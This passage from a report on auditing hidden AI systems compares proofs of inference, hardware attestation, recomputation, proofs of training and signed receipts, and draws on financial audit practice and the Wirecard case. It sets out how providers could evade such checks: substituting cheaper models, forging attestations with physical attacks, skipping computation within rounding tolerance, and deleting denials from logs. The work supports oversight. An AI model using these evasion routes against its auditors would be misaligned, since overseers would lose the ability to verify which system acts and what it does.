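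FlashProve starts after the model has finished its reply. Ordinary text generation produces one token at a time, but FlashProve already has the whole text and can process the tokens together. It can also combine requests from different customers, which then share the random checks on the weights. Proving 24 requests together takes 223 seconds, compared with about 23 minutes one by one. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a slightly higher speed for batches of 64, but Anthropic warns that batches of this size are unreliable on a chip with 80 GB of memory.

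The size of the numbers also affects how much processing is needed. zkLLM calculates with numbers of about 256 bits, which a processor has to handle in several pieces, while FlashProve uses 64-bit numbers, which fit into a single machine word.

A proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). That ratio compares proving with the time an efficient server needs to read the same text. Because reading is much quicker per token than writing, the ratio should be lower for a service that spends most of its GPU time writing long replies.

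### What the proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the first output token and shows that the committed model gave it the highest score. This is a weak test of identity, because a cheaper model will often produce the same first token. An optional setting checks every token in the reply with no measurable increase in proving time, so an auditor should probably always ask for it.

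The optional setting applies a looser standard than "highest score". Neither setting checks sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that most chatbots use to vary their replies. Solberg also points out that if the provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes because it is valid for the shorter reply. Prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, which rules out long documents and most long conversations.

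Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security arguments in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the Lean proofs show that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also cover a slow checking program written in Lean, which accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. A fast C++ version agreed with this program on every test proof, but no proof shows that the two always agree.

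The program that generates the proofs has no such guarantee. This should concern the provider more than the auditor, because a bug there might leak the weights or stop an honest provider from producing a proof, but it can't make a sound checker accept a false statement. An auditor who doubted the C++ program could rerun a few important proofs through the Lean one. People still have to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express what the paper claims, and Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly.

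### When an honest answer fails

The most serious difficulty is that FlashProve, like most proof systems, works on a version of the model converted to whole numbers, while normal servers use floating-point numbers. Solberg reports that the two versions had different highest-scoring tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another.

Suppose the insurer honestly serves the ordinary version, and the two versions disagree at 6.8% of positions, with each disagreement independent of the others. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would then match completely. Models may agree more often on their own replies than on Wikipedia articles, but the insurer could hardly promise an exact proof of every reply.

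*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that failures to produce a proof can leak information. Whether the two versions agree depends on the model's hidden calculations, so someone who recorded which requests failed could gradually learn about those calculations.

Solberg's own system, Sable, avoids the problem because the provider serves the whole-number version to its customers. Its proofs cover the whole reply, including the random sampling and where the model stopped. The loss in quality seems tolerable. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and within 1.7 points on school mathematics problems. With a different model, Qwen2.5-32B, Sable proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about 6.4 cents.

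But Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a model's secret weights, so for now the system suits models whose weights are already public.

Song instead leaves the server's calculations unchanged. The provider commits to the intermediate results of each reply's computation and proves that randomly selected steps are correct to within the expected rounding error.

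Song's default is designed to catch a provider that gets at least half the computation wrong. The system uses three separate samples, and each needs 105 checks because the provider derives the sample from a hash and could retry in private up to 2⁶⁴ times. Twenty checks would keep the chance of escape below one in a million for a single attempt. With 105, the chance that any of the 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is about 1 in 2⁴¹. If an outsider supplies the randomness and the auditor accepts a somewhat weaker guarantee, 51 checks are enough.

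A provider could still replace 49% of the tokens in every reply and pass. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% makes the proof take 6.6 times as much computation. The system is also at an early stage. Song, who works alone, has run the full set of 153 checks on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has not yet finished the zero-knowledge argument for the newest version.

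### How many answers to check

At 110 tokens a second, one H100 can prove about 9.5 million tokens a day. A service that handles a billion tokens a day, counting both prompts and replies, would need about 105 such chips to prove everything. In the test that checked whole replies, FlashProve covered only 39.1 reply tokens a second, so proving a billion reply tokens a day would take about 296 chips. The proofs for a billion tokens a day, prompts and replies combined, would fill about 18 TB, and the service would use up its commitment in a little over two weeks. It would then need a new commitment, and the auditor would have to confirm that this fixed the same weights.

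Checking a random 1% of requests needs only about one chip, or three if the billion counts replies alone. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of checks, not the percentage of requests checked. As with OATH's live checks, 300 random proofs have a 95% chance of catching a provider that takes 1% of its answers from another model, if every such answer fails its check. One H100 can produce 300 proofs in about 47 minutes.

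The insurer must commit to its answers before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could use the audited model for the selected customers and a cheaper one for everybody else. It could do this by publishing a single hash of the day's prompts and answers at the end of each day. The auditor would then pick which answers the insurer has to prove came from the audited model. This works only if the hash covers every prompt and answer from that day.

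Some substituted answers will pass the check. Suppose the auditor checks only the first token, and the cheaper model picks the same one 80% of the time. Only 20% of substituted answers would then fail, so if 1% of answers were substituted, the auditor would need about 1,500 checks to have a 95% chance of catching one. Honest answers can also fail. If 6.8% of them fail because of rounding, a single failure doesn't prove substitution. Even if every substituted answer fails, the auditor would need roughly 8,400 checks to distinguish that background rate from the slightly higher one that a 1% substitution would cause.

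The sample also has to be large enough for the claim being audited. Suppose the chatbot passed 30,000 tests, which supports a claim that it discloses personal details in fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies. If 300 identity checks all pass, as many as 1% of live answers could still have come from another model. If that model leaked details every time, the live failure rate could be about 1.01%, or 100 times the claimed limit. An auditor would need about 30,000 identity checks, as many as the original tests, to keep the possible failure rate below 2 in 10,000. FlashProve would need a little over three days on one chip to produce the 30,000 identity checks.

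A customer may also act on a tampered reply before the check fails, because the proof arrives after the reply. Neither Anthropic nor any other developer plans to use FlashProve in its own service, according to *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation takes much less computation because the chip runs the model almost as usual. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlined a design that uses attestation to protect model weights and customer data. As a server starts up, a security chip hashes each piece of software the server loads, and the combined hash identifies exactly what is running. A separate key server compares this hash with the approved one and releases the weights' decryption key only if the two hashes match.

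To prove a model's identity, the approved software would also have to hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the signed statement. The auditor could then compare it with the hash of the audited model's weights. In benchmarks, the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all.

The same hardware can run an audit in which neither side sees the other's secrets:

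1. The insurer and the auditor inspect the audit program and agree on its hash.
2. The insurer encrypts its weights, and the auditor encrypts the test cases.
3. The chip starts the program and signs its hash. Each side releases its key only if the hash is the agreed one.
4. The program runs the tests and outputs the score, along with the hash of the model it tested.

In 2025, researchers built such a prototype, Attestable Audits, and ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. This arrangement also keeps the test cases secret from the insurer, so the auditor can reuse them. But the insurer has to read the audit program carefully, because a malicious one could leak the model's weights disguised as scores. If live servers attest to the same model hash, the result also applies to the service customers use.

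The auditor has to trust both whoever looks after the machine and the chip's manufacturer, which installs or certifies the key that signs the statements. Anthropic noted that methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established, and that it would rely on its computing suppliers to keep the data centres physically secure.

Attestation can also help the provider without giving outsiders any information. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Google's Private AI Compute, in which a server receives its credentials only after its attestation matches Google's internal reference values. This helps Google detect a compromised server, but an auditor who can't see the reference values has to trust Google about what they represent. Google also designs the AI chips involved, so trusting the manufacturer largely means trusting the provider.

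Physical attacks are a particular problem for audits because the party under suspicion often controls the building where the servers are kept. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which places a small device between a server's processor and its memory modules. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they recovered the keys that sign attestations on recent Intel machines and could then forge attestations that looked genuine. They also used the attack to bypass attestation on Nvidia's confidential GPUs. Battering RAM, published the same month, used a $50 device against an older type of memory. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as outside what their products protect against.

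An auditor can reduce the risk by requiring the provider to rent machines from an independent cloud company. Forging an attestation would then require that company's help or a break-in. Locked cages and tamper-evident seals would also help. But attestation alone is weak evidence when the provider owns the servers and has a strong reason to cheat.

### Running the model again

A regulator with access to the weights, perhaps on the insurer's premises, can check an answer more simply. The regulator hashes the weights to confirm that they match the commitment, then runs a sample of logged prompts and compares the outputs with the logged answers. Each check takes about as much computation as the original answer, or less if the regulator runs the model over the finished reply in one pass.

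Even if the claimed model was used, running it again on the same prompt may produce a different answer, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. On AI chips, the order of addition depends partly on how many requests they are handling at once, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores highest, and every later token may then differ.

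Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this happens even when the provider turns off random sampling, and even on one's own hardware. Routines that add numbers in the same order, however many requests arrive together, fix the problem. Early versions were roughly 20% slower, but the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 model, released in 2026, describes such routines with very little overhead. That removes one of the main objections to exact recomputation, although the regulator still has to match the provider's chips and software closely.

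With routines like these, an auditor may not need to repeat the whole calculation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) consider two competing servers that give different answers, at least one of which is honest. The auditor asks both for their intermediate results halfway through. If these match, the first disagreement comes later, and if they differ, it comes earlier. Each question halves the steps left to search, so 20 questions are enough for a calculation of a million steps. The auditor then recalculates only the disputed step. The auditor does very little computation, but both servers need a copy of the model, and the method fails if they collude.

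Other methods accept small differences. TOPLOC, from 2025, stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations as it generates text. A verifier who has the weights can later run the same text through the model and check that the activations are close enough. The fingerprints take 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 GB for a billion tokens. A regulator might have the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. According to Song, fingerprints work well for someone who has all three, but customers of a closed service never do.

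Tolerance for rounding also lets a provider skip some computation. Song measured how much a provider could skip on one small model by ignoring the parts of the text to which the model gives the least weight, while keeping each step within the permitted rounding. The maximum was 12–15% with 4,000 tokens of text and 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000. The answers might be almost as good, but they would not come from the calculation that the auditor tested.

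Anchuri and colleagues also propose a check for cases with only one server, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The provider commits to every intermediate result and reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. The auditor checks that each follows from the ones before it. Because a different model produces different values almost everywhere, a few paths should expose it. The researchers tried several ways of forging a convincing set of intermediate results, and none succeeded. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that forgery is impossible, and a provider that altered only a small part of the calculation would be more likely to escape detection.

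Some services already use cryptography to hide customers' prompts from the provider. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adapts that protection to also check which model produced an answer. One version was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method on a single step of Llama-2-7B, but again it does not offer an equivalent guarantee.

| Method | Extra computing cost | Whom the auditor trusts | Main way it fails |
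|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time, for each answer proved | Nobody at the provider, but the checking software must be correct | The live service uses different arithmetic, so honest answers fail |
| Attestation | Usually a few per cent, on every answer | The chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine | Someone with physical access steals the signing key |
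| Recomputation | About one more run, for each answer checked | Whoever holds the second copy of the weights | Tolerance for rounding hides small changes |

For a regulator who can work on site, recomputing a random sample looks like the best choice today. It takes little computation and can cover long conversations that FlashProve can't. Proofs of inference are more useful when nobody outside the company may hold the weights, or when customers want to check answers themselves.

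### What identity leaves open

Proving that a live model is the one that was audited extends the audit's findings to it, including any mistakes. If the audit missed that the model leaks an address whenever a customer mentions a former spouse, the live model will leak it too, and each of those answers will come with a valid proof. 孙 describes a related use that Anthropic has suggested, in which a company proves that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a software update and found none. The proof would establish that the model did the work, but the software could still have flaws that the model missed or was instructed to ignore.

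Hidden instructions are also a problem for the insurer's chatbot. Companies usually place them before the customer's question, and changing them can change the answers as much as changing the model would. Anyone checking a FlashProve proof needs the whole input, so the insurer would have to disclose its instructions, which would also use up part of the 1,024-token limit. Song's design instead commits to the instructions along with the weights and proves that the provider used them, without showing the instructions to the customer.

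Filters are harder to cover because they are often separate from the model. Suppose the insurer passed its audit with a filter that removed addresses from replies, then switched it off to make the chatbot faster. The same model would still write every answer, so the identity proofs would pass even though more addresses reached customers. An attestation could detect the change if the signed statement covered the filter. Song's first version leaves out filters that are themselves models, but Song suggests that a provider could give each one its own commitment.

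## Data, training records and missing entries: what a proof takes on trust

A proof can cover the model, its instructions and its filters and still use bad data. If the insurer commits to 10,000 case files and proves a figure about them, the proof is just as valid if the insurer invented some of the files, picked the easy cases or deleted the embarrassing ones. The same problem affects the model's training data. A proof of training addresses part of it by showing that the model was trained on a specific set of records.

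### Proving each training step

A model learns by repeating a short calculation many times. Suppose a model has a single weight, 0.5, and predicts a payout by multiplying the repair estimate by it. For an estimate of 4 (in thousands of dollars) it predicts 2, but the correct payout was 3. Under a standard rule, the training program doubles the error of −1 and multiplies it by the input, giving −8. It then subtracts a small fraction of that amount, say 1%, from the weight, which rises to 0.58. The model would now predict 2.32 for the same estimate, which is closer to 3.

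Engineers call these stages the forward pass (the prediction), the backward pass (working out the −8) and the update. A proof of training shows that the provider did all three correctly at every step:

1. The provider commits to each training record. It starts from random weights or from a public model.
2. A random value that the provider can't control fixes the order of the records. Otherwise the provider could use the order itself to plant hidden behaviour.
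3. For each batch of records, the provider proves that the three stages turn the old weights into the new ones.
4. The provider publishes a commitment to the final weights, which later proofs can refer to.

Each step has to start from the weights the previous step produced, so the provider can't insert a record it hasn't committed to.

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built ZkAudit, a system of this kind for image classifiers and small recommender systems. After the proof of training, an auditor can send a question written as a program. The provider runs it on the committed data and weights, then returns the answer with a proof that the program ran correctly. The provider could refuse a program that printed the training data.

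| Audit question | Test data | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does any training image closely resemble a rights holder's work? | 1,020 photographs of flowers | $108 |
| Where does the model rank a given film, to within 5 percentage points? | Film ratings | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | Film ratings | $10.59 |
| How would recommendations change if the provider had trained the model differently? | Film ratings | $8,456 |

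The last question costs the most because the provider has to prove two complete training runs. At the cloud prices the researchers used, $108 pays for about 84 hours on one machine, which seems to cover only the copyright question. Proving the training of an image classifier cost at least $282 if its accuracy had to stay within one percentage point of normal. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, but proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

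The copyright audit compares a numerical summary of each training image with a summary of the rights holder's work, so the result depends on how similar two images must be to count as a match. It also covers only the committed images, so if the provider started from a public model trained on copyrighted photographs, the audit would miss them.

Language models are at least a thousand times larger than these classifiers. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves all three stages for language models, but only for a common type of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The proof therefore doesn't show how the original model was trained. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as running the step. At that rate, proving a short run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours.

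### Proving the result of training

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, avoids this work by leaving the training steps out of the proof. It proves how well a finished model does on text that the auditor chooses after the provider has committed to the weights, although the paper calls this a proof of training.

The usual measure is the model's loss. The loss for each word in the text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. It is 0 if the model was certain of the correct word, and it rises as that probability falls. The provider proves that the total loss is within a range the auditor has set. *zkLLMPoT* cites an example in which further training on biomedical text cut the average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, which is like raising the typical probability of the correct word from 27% to 37%. An auditor could therefore use loss to test a provider's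 claim to have adapted its model to medicine.

For a passage of 512 tokens, the reported proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. For the smaller models, the provider also needs 138 to 206 seconds to commit to the weights, but only once. The researchers calculated these times by measuring the operations separately on synthetic numbers, estimating some of the times from those measurements, and adding everything up. They did not time one complete proof. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of passages, 1,000 passages would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models.

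The proof doesn't show how the model was made, so a provider that had stolen a rival's weights could pass. An auditor could also use the loss to check whether a copyrighted passage was in the training data, since a very low loss suggests that the model has memorised it. But stock phrases have a low loss too, and a model can train on a book without memorising it. ZkAudit can show much more firmly what was in the committed training data, though only for small models.

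### When the data break the assumptions

Outside testing can't verify some promises about training, including differential privacy. Meta used this technique to add noise to its race totals, and it can also protect the people whose records train a model. At each training step, the provider limits how far any one record can move the weights, then adds enough random noise to hide a movement of that size. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company may be tempted to add less of it or none, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) points out. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that a training algorithm can pass any black-box audit and still offer no privacy, because it could contain a hidden trigger that makes it output its training data.

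A proof of training can show that the provider applied the limit and added the noise, but producing one can be slow. *zkLLMPoT* reports that one such system, Confidential-DPproof, takes 100 hours for a model with only 41,000 parameters, with the auditor online throughout. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* proposes a less demanding check, in which a secure processor monitors ordinary AI chips as they train the model, but the auditor then has to trust that processor.

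Luck and colleagues showed that even a correct proof can mislead, because the noise is only large enough to hide one record and a person may have several. In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy setting. If ε is 0.5, that factor is about 1.65. For someone with ten records, it rises to e⁵, or about 148, which is hardly any protection.

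The researchers had in mind a dishonest provider that duplicates certain people's records. An honest insurer could duplicate people's records by accident if it treated each case as a separate person, since some policyholders will have submitted ten cases over the years.

### Records signed at the source

As one remedy, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record with a secret digital key. The provider would then prove that every record has a valid signature and that no two come from the same person, without showing the records. Nobody has yet built an efficient version or proved that it would stop other kinds of forgery. A trusted body would also have to ensure that each person had only one key, because otherwise the provider could invent keys as easily as records.

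The hospital that issued the bill or the garage that estimated the repair would be a better signer for the insurer's data than the policyholder, who isn't an independent witness to the loss. Financial auditors similarly have a bank confirm a company's balance to them directly. Allen and colleagues note that a hospital would need more than a conventional web server to sign its records. Their alternative is an oracle, a service that lets a patient fetch a record from the hospital's website and prove that it arrived unaltered. The hospital doesn't have to change anything and may not know the patient has exported the record.

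Both methods prove where a record came from, but not that it is true. A garage can sign an inflated estimate.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It ties a model to an approved dataset, such as one hospital's patient records, without proving every training step, and produces a proof in under a second. The researchers describe the guarantee as statistical evidence that the model could not have reached its current state without the approved data. That alone wouldn't rule out that the model was also trained on other data.

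Genuine records can also mislead if the provider chooses which ones to use. An insurer with 50,000 signed bills could test its model on the 10,000 that suit it best. To prevent this, the hospitals could also sign a count of the bills they sent. If a hospital reports 2,140 bills for March and the insurer has committed to 1,900, the auditor knows that 240 are missing.

### Decisions missing from the log

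Policyholders are the best outside witnesses to the insurer's own decisions. Suppose the insurer approved 8,000 of 10,000 cases from group A and 7,500 of 10,000 from group B, a gap of five percentage points. If it leaves 500 of group B's denials out of its log, the group's approval rate becomes 7,500 out of 9,500, or 78.9%, and the gap shrinks to 1.1 points. The insurer can then commit to that log and produce a valid proof that its gap is below two points.

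Receipts and a public commitment would make this much riskier:

1. When a policyholder submits a case, the insurer returns a signed receipt with the time and a hash of the case. It signs a second receipt for the decision.
2. As with the chatbot's answers, the insurer publishes a single hash of the whole log each day. Everyone must see the same hash, or the insurer could keep one log for policyholders and another for the auditor.
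3. Policyholders ask for proof that the log contains their case and the right decision. As with FlashProve's commitment to its weights, this takes only 20 hashes for a log of a million entries.
4. The auditor accepts only figures that the insurer has proved from the log behind the published hash.

A policyholder whose case is missing has a signed receipt that the insurer can't match to an entry, and a court or regulator can verify the mismatch. Policyholders need a receipt for submitting a case because otherwise an insurer could hide a difficult case by never deciding it.

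Dropped decisions can be detected even if few people check their receipts. If the insurer drops 500 decisions and each affected person has an independent 1% chance of checking, the chance that at least one person notices is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If it drops only 50, the chance is about 40%. The insurer might also be able to guess who won't check. If it drops decisions about 500 people who each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of checking, there is a 78% chance that nobody notices. An app that checked every receipt automatically, or a consumer group that collected receipts and checked them in bulk, would remove most of this advantage.

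One missing entry could result from a computer fault, so the auditor should then check a random sample of receipts. If 50 of 1,000 receipts from group B have no matching entry, about 5% of the group's cases are missing, or 500 out of 10,000. Receipts don't help against invented cases, because there is no real policyholder to complain.

### What X's published code leaves open

Publishing an AI system's code leaves similar gaps. Twitter released its recommendation algorithm in 2023 without the model's weights. In January 2026 the company, by then called X, published the code behind its "For You" feed. Researchers called it a redacted version (Çelebi, 2026, *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version*). Elon Musk promised in July to publish the company's entire codebase after a security review. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, pointed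 out that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) reported that this time Musk also invited outside reviewers to check that the published code matched what X's servers were running. Without that check, readers can study the code but can't tell whether X uses it to rank their posts. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reported on 14 August that X had published the "For You" code, including its filter for problematic content. It is unclear whether any outside reviewer has compared it with the live system.

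SpaceX's AI division asked Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, to help with the release. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, warned that releasing the weights alone could create a risk of fraud and would not establish which system X had released. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues had similarly argued that even if Twitter proved that its model had ranked some posts correctly, an auditor would still need evidence that the input data were genuine and that Twitter had prepared them properly for the model.

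According to Tang, operating system makers now commonly use reproducible builds, in which each component has a hash that identifies it, but the most advanced AI models have no such identifier.

Outsiders also can't confirm that a developer has released all of its test transcripts. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing a safety test each time. A developer that runs the test five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one pass, and it could publish one passing transcript, unaltered, and leave out the rest.

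Tang proposes that developers include a hash in the name of every deployed version and make its answers repeatable. They would record safety tests inside secure hardware, with complete transcripts. They would also place an exact copy of the deployed model in escrow and release it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models surpass it on every risk being tracked. Anyone could then check the hash and the transcripts. Until then, developers could supply proofs of inference.

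The recording would stop a developer from cutting an awkward passage out of a transcript. But the developer could still record five runs and publish only one, unless it had to register each run publicly before starting it.

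## Comparison with financial audit

Financial auditors also have to judge records written by the company itself, which has reasons to make itself look good. Shareholders and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion without seeing the books. These audits work partly because of their methods and partly because financial auditors have rights that AI auditors mostly lack.

### How a financial auditor reaches an opinion

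Auditors in most countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), and auditors of listed US companies follow similar national standards. Under ISA 200, auditors aim for reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence but not certainty.

Suppose the insurer's accounts show that it paid policyholders $60 million last year. The managers are then claiming that the payments happened, that they belong to that year, that none is missing, and that the amounts are right. Auditors call these claims assertions and need evidence for each. Tracing recorded payments to the bank can show that they are real, but it can't reveal a payment that nobody recorded.

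The auditor next decides how large an error must be to matter. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. ISA 320 gives the example of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer. If the insurer earned $40 million before tax, the same percentage would set the threshold at $2 million. The auditor would then work to a lower figure, say $1.5 million, because several small errors can add up to a material one.

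Auditors also test the company's controls, such as a rule that two employees must approve every large payment. Good controls reduce the amount of other testing needed. For example, an auditor may want at most a 5% risk that the accounts contain a material error that the tests miss. If the auditor thinks there is a 40% chance of a material error, the remaining tests can miss it at most one time in eight. If good controls lower that chance to 10%, the tests can miss it up to half the time. ISA 200 describes this relationship but doesn't require auditors to quantify it.

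To test the payments themselves, an auditor can treat the $60 million as 60 million separate dollars, pick dollars at a regular interval from a random start, and check the payments that contain them. For 95% confidence, the interval is the tolerable error divided by 3, the same 3 as in the rule for clean test results. With a tolerable error of $1.5 million, the interval is $500,000, so the auditor picks 120 dollars. Any payment of $500,000 or more is certain to be checked, while a $5,000 payment has a 1 in 100 chance. If every payment checked is right, the auditor can be 95% confident that the total is not overstated by more than $1.5 million. This method can't find unrecorded payments, because they contain no recorded dollars.

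ISA 500 treats evidence as generally more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly. When an auditor uses the company's own figures, ISA 500 also requires the auditor to test whether they are accurate and complete. Guidehouse could do this only in part when it recalculated Meta's results from Meta's counts. When an auditor asks a bank to confirm the company's balance, ISA 505 requires the auditor to control the process by choosing whom to ask, sending the request and receiving the reply directly.

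After a full audit, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects. In a review, which gives only limited assurance, the auditor mostly questions managers and looks for figures that seem out of line, then reports having found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong.

### Matching the steps to a hidden AI system

| Financial audit | Hidden AI system | Main weakness of the AI version |
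|---|---|---|
| Managers' assertions | The provider's claim, such as an error rate below 5% | No standard list of what a provider must assert |
| Ledger | A decision log, fixed by a commitment | The provider can leave out a denial without upsetting any total |
| Bank confirmation | Receipts and letters that users hold | Each user sees only their own cases |
| Recalculation | Recalculation from counts, or a zero-knowledge proof | Both take the inputs on trust |
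| Materiality | The error tolerance | No agreed way to set it |
| Tests of controls | Checks of release approvals, logging and monitoring | The auditor has to get inside the company |
| Sampling of transactions | Random test cases or random live decisions | Test cases may not resemble live ones |

An AI auditor can have an advantage over a financial auditor in recalculation. A zero-knowledge proof can cover every entry in a log without showing the auditor any of them, whereas a financial auditor usually checks a sample and has to see it.

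The comparison is weakest when it comes to the ledger. When the insurer pays a policyholder $5,000, its accountants record the payment twice, as a fall in cash and as a cost. The bank keeps its own record. If the insurer hid $1 million of payments, its books would show $1 million more cash than the bank's record. Double entry can't prevent fraud, but a false entry usually needs a second one, often in an account for which an outsider holds the true figure.

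An AI system's behaviour has no such total. An auditor could match the approvals in the insurer's log to its payments, but denials involve no payment, so the insurer could delete 500 of them and its accounts would still balance. An auditor might also compare the number of the chatbot's logged replies with the insurer's computing bills, but this would not show what the replies contained.

Accounting also has agreed rules about what to count and when. These rules leave room for judgement, especially about future losses, but two accountants with the same records should calculate similar profits. AI auditors can choose between different definitions of fairness, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions from the same decision log.

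Audit findings also go out of date faster for an AI model than for a set of accounts. Accounts describe a year that has ended, so what the insurer does in March can't make the figure for last year's payments wrong. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. They judge that assurance about logging and access controls lasts longer, and assurance about who makes decisions lasts longest. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three more could appear before the next annual audit.

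### When a company refuses access

Financial auditors usually have a legal right of access. In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 gives them the right to see a company's books at any time and to demand explanations from its staff. Knowingly giving them a materially false answer is a crime.

ISA 705 covers what happens if managers still hold something back. The auditor asks them to lift the restriction, raises it with the board if they refuse, and looks for other evidence. If there is none and the gap could matter, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for the part the auditor could not check. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor either disclaims an opinion, which means giving none, or resigns. The US securities regulator generally does not accept accounts with a qualified or disclaimed opinion, so withholding information from an auditor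 can put a company's stock market listing at risk.

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite ISA 705 and its US equivalent. This seems to go further than those standards. A financial auditor who is refused access can treat the accounts as unverified, but needs evidence of a material misstatement to issue an adverse opinion, which declares the accounts wrong.

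AI companies can often refuse outside testing with much milder consequences than companies that refuse a financial auditor's requests. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The refusal made the news but did not lead to a qualified opinion, because nobody was required to issue an opinion.

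### What an auditor with only outside evidence could sign

Suppose the insurer gives an auditor only what any customer gets. The auditor writes 30,000 questions, sends them to the chatbot through ordinary accounts over two weeks in March, and finds no reply that discloses another customer's details. The auditor could sign a positive opinion that the chatbot's failure rate on questions of that kind was below 1 in 10,000 during those two weeks.

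The insurer's own claim is about the questions its customers ask. The auditor hasn't seen those questions, doesn't know which filters were running and can't tell whether the insurer recognised the accounts. If the regulator wanted an opinion on that claim, the auditor should probably disclaim one. A qualified opinion would suit a smaller gap in the evidence, such as missing records for one minor product.

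Limited assurance doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor agrees to do less work but still needs the records for that work. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past accounts, also requires the auditor to give a qualified conclusion, or none, if they can't get the necessary evidence.

In a more limited format, called agreed-upon procedures, the auditor lists the checks and their results and gives no opinion. Typical entries would be "We recalculated 1,200 rates from the company's counts and found no differences" and "We checked this proof against the published commitment, and it passed". This format suits aggregated data and proofs well because it makes clear that someone else has to decide whether the inputs were true.

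### Wirecard and confirmations that were not independent

Legal access doesn't help much if the auditor accepts evidence from the wrong source. Wirecard, a payments company, was one of Germany's 30 leading listed companies when it collapsed in June 2020. Its balance sheet included €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, that trustees supposedly held in Asian bank accounts. The money almost certainly never existed. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade.

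EY had a right under German law to see Wirecard's books and question its managers. But the *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY did not directly ask a Singapore bank about accounts said to hold up to €1 billion. It relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. Wirecard later told EY that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. In 2020 those banks told EY that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

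EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world. That may explain why the documents looked convincing, but one reply from the Singapore bank could have exposed the fraud years earlier. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

The regulator checking the insurer's log against policyholders' letters would make the same mistake if it asked the insurer to collect the letters, because the insurer would choose which policyholders to approach and could alter their letters. Following ISA 505, the regulator would choose the policyholders, write to them and receive their replies directly. It would still need a list of policyholders from another source, or a way to test that the insurer's list was complete.

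### Four assurance levels for AI

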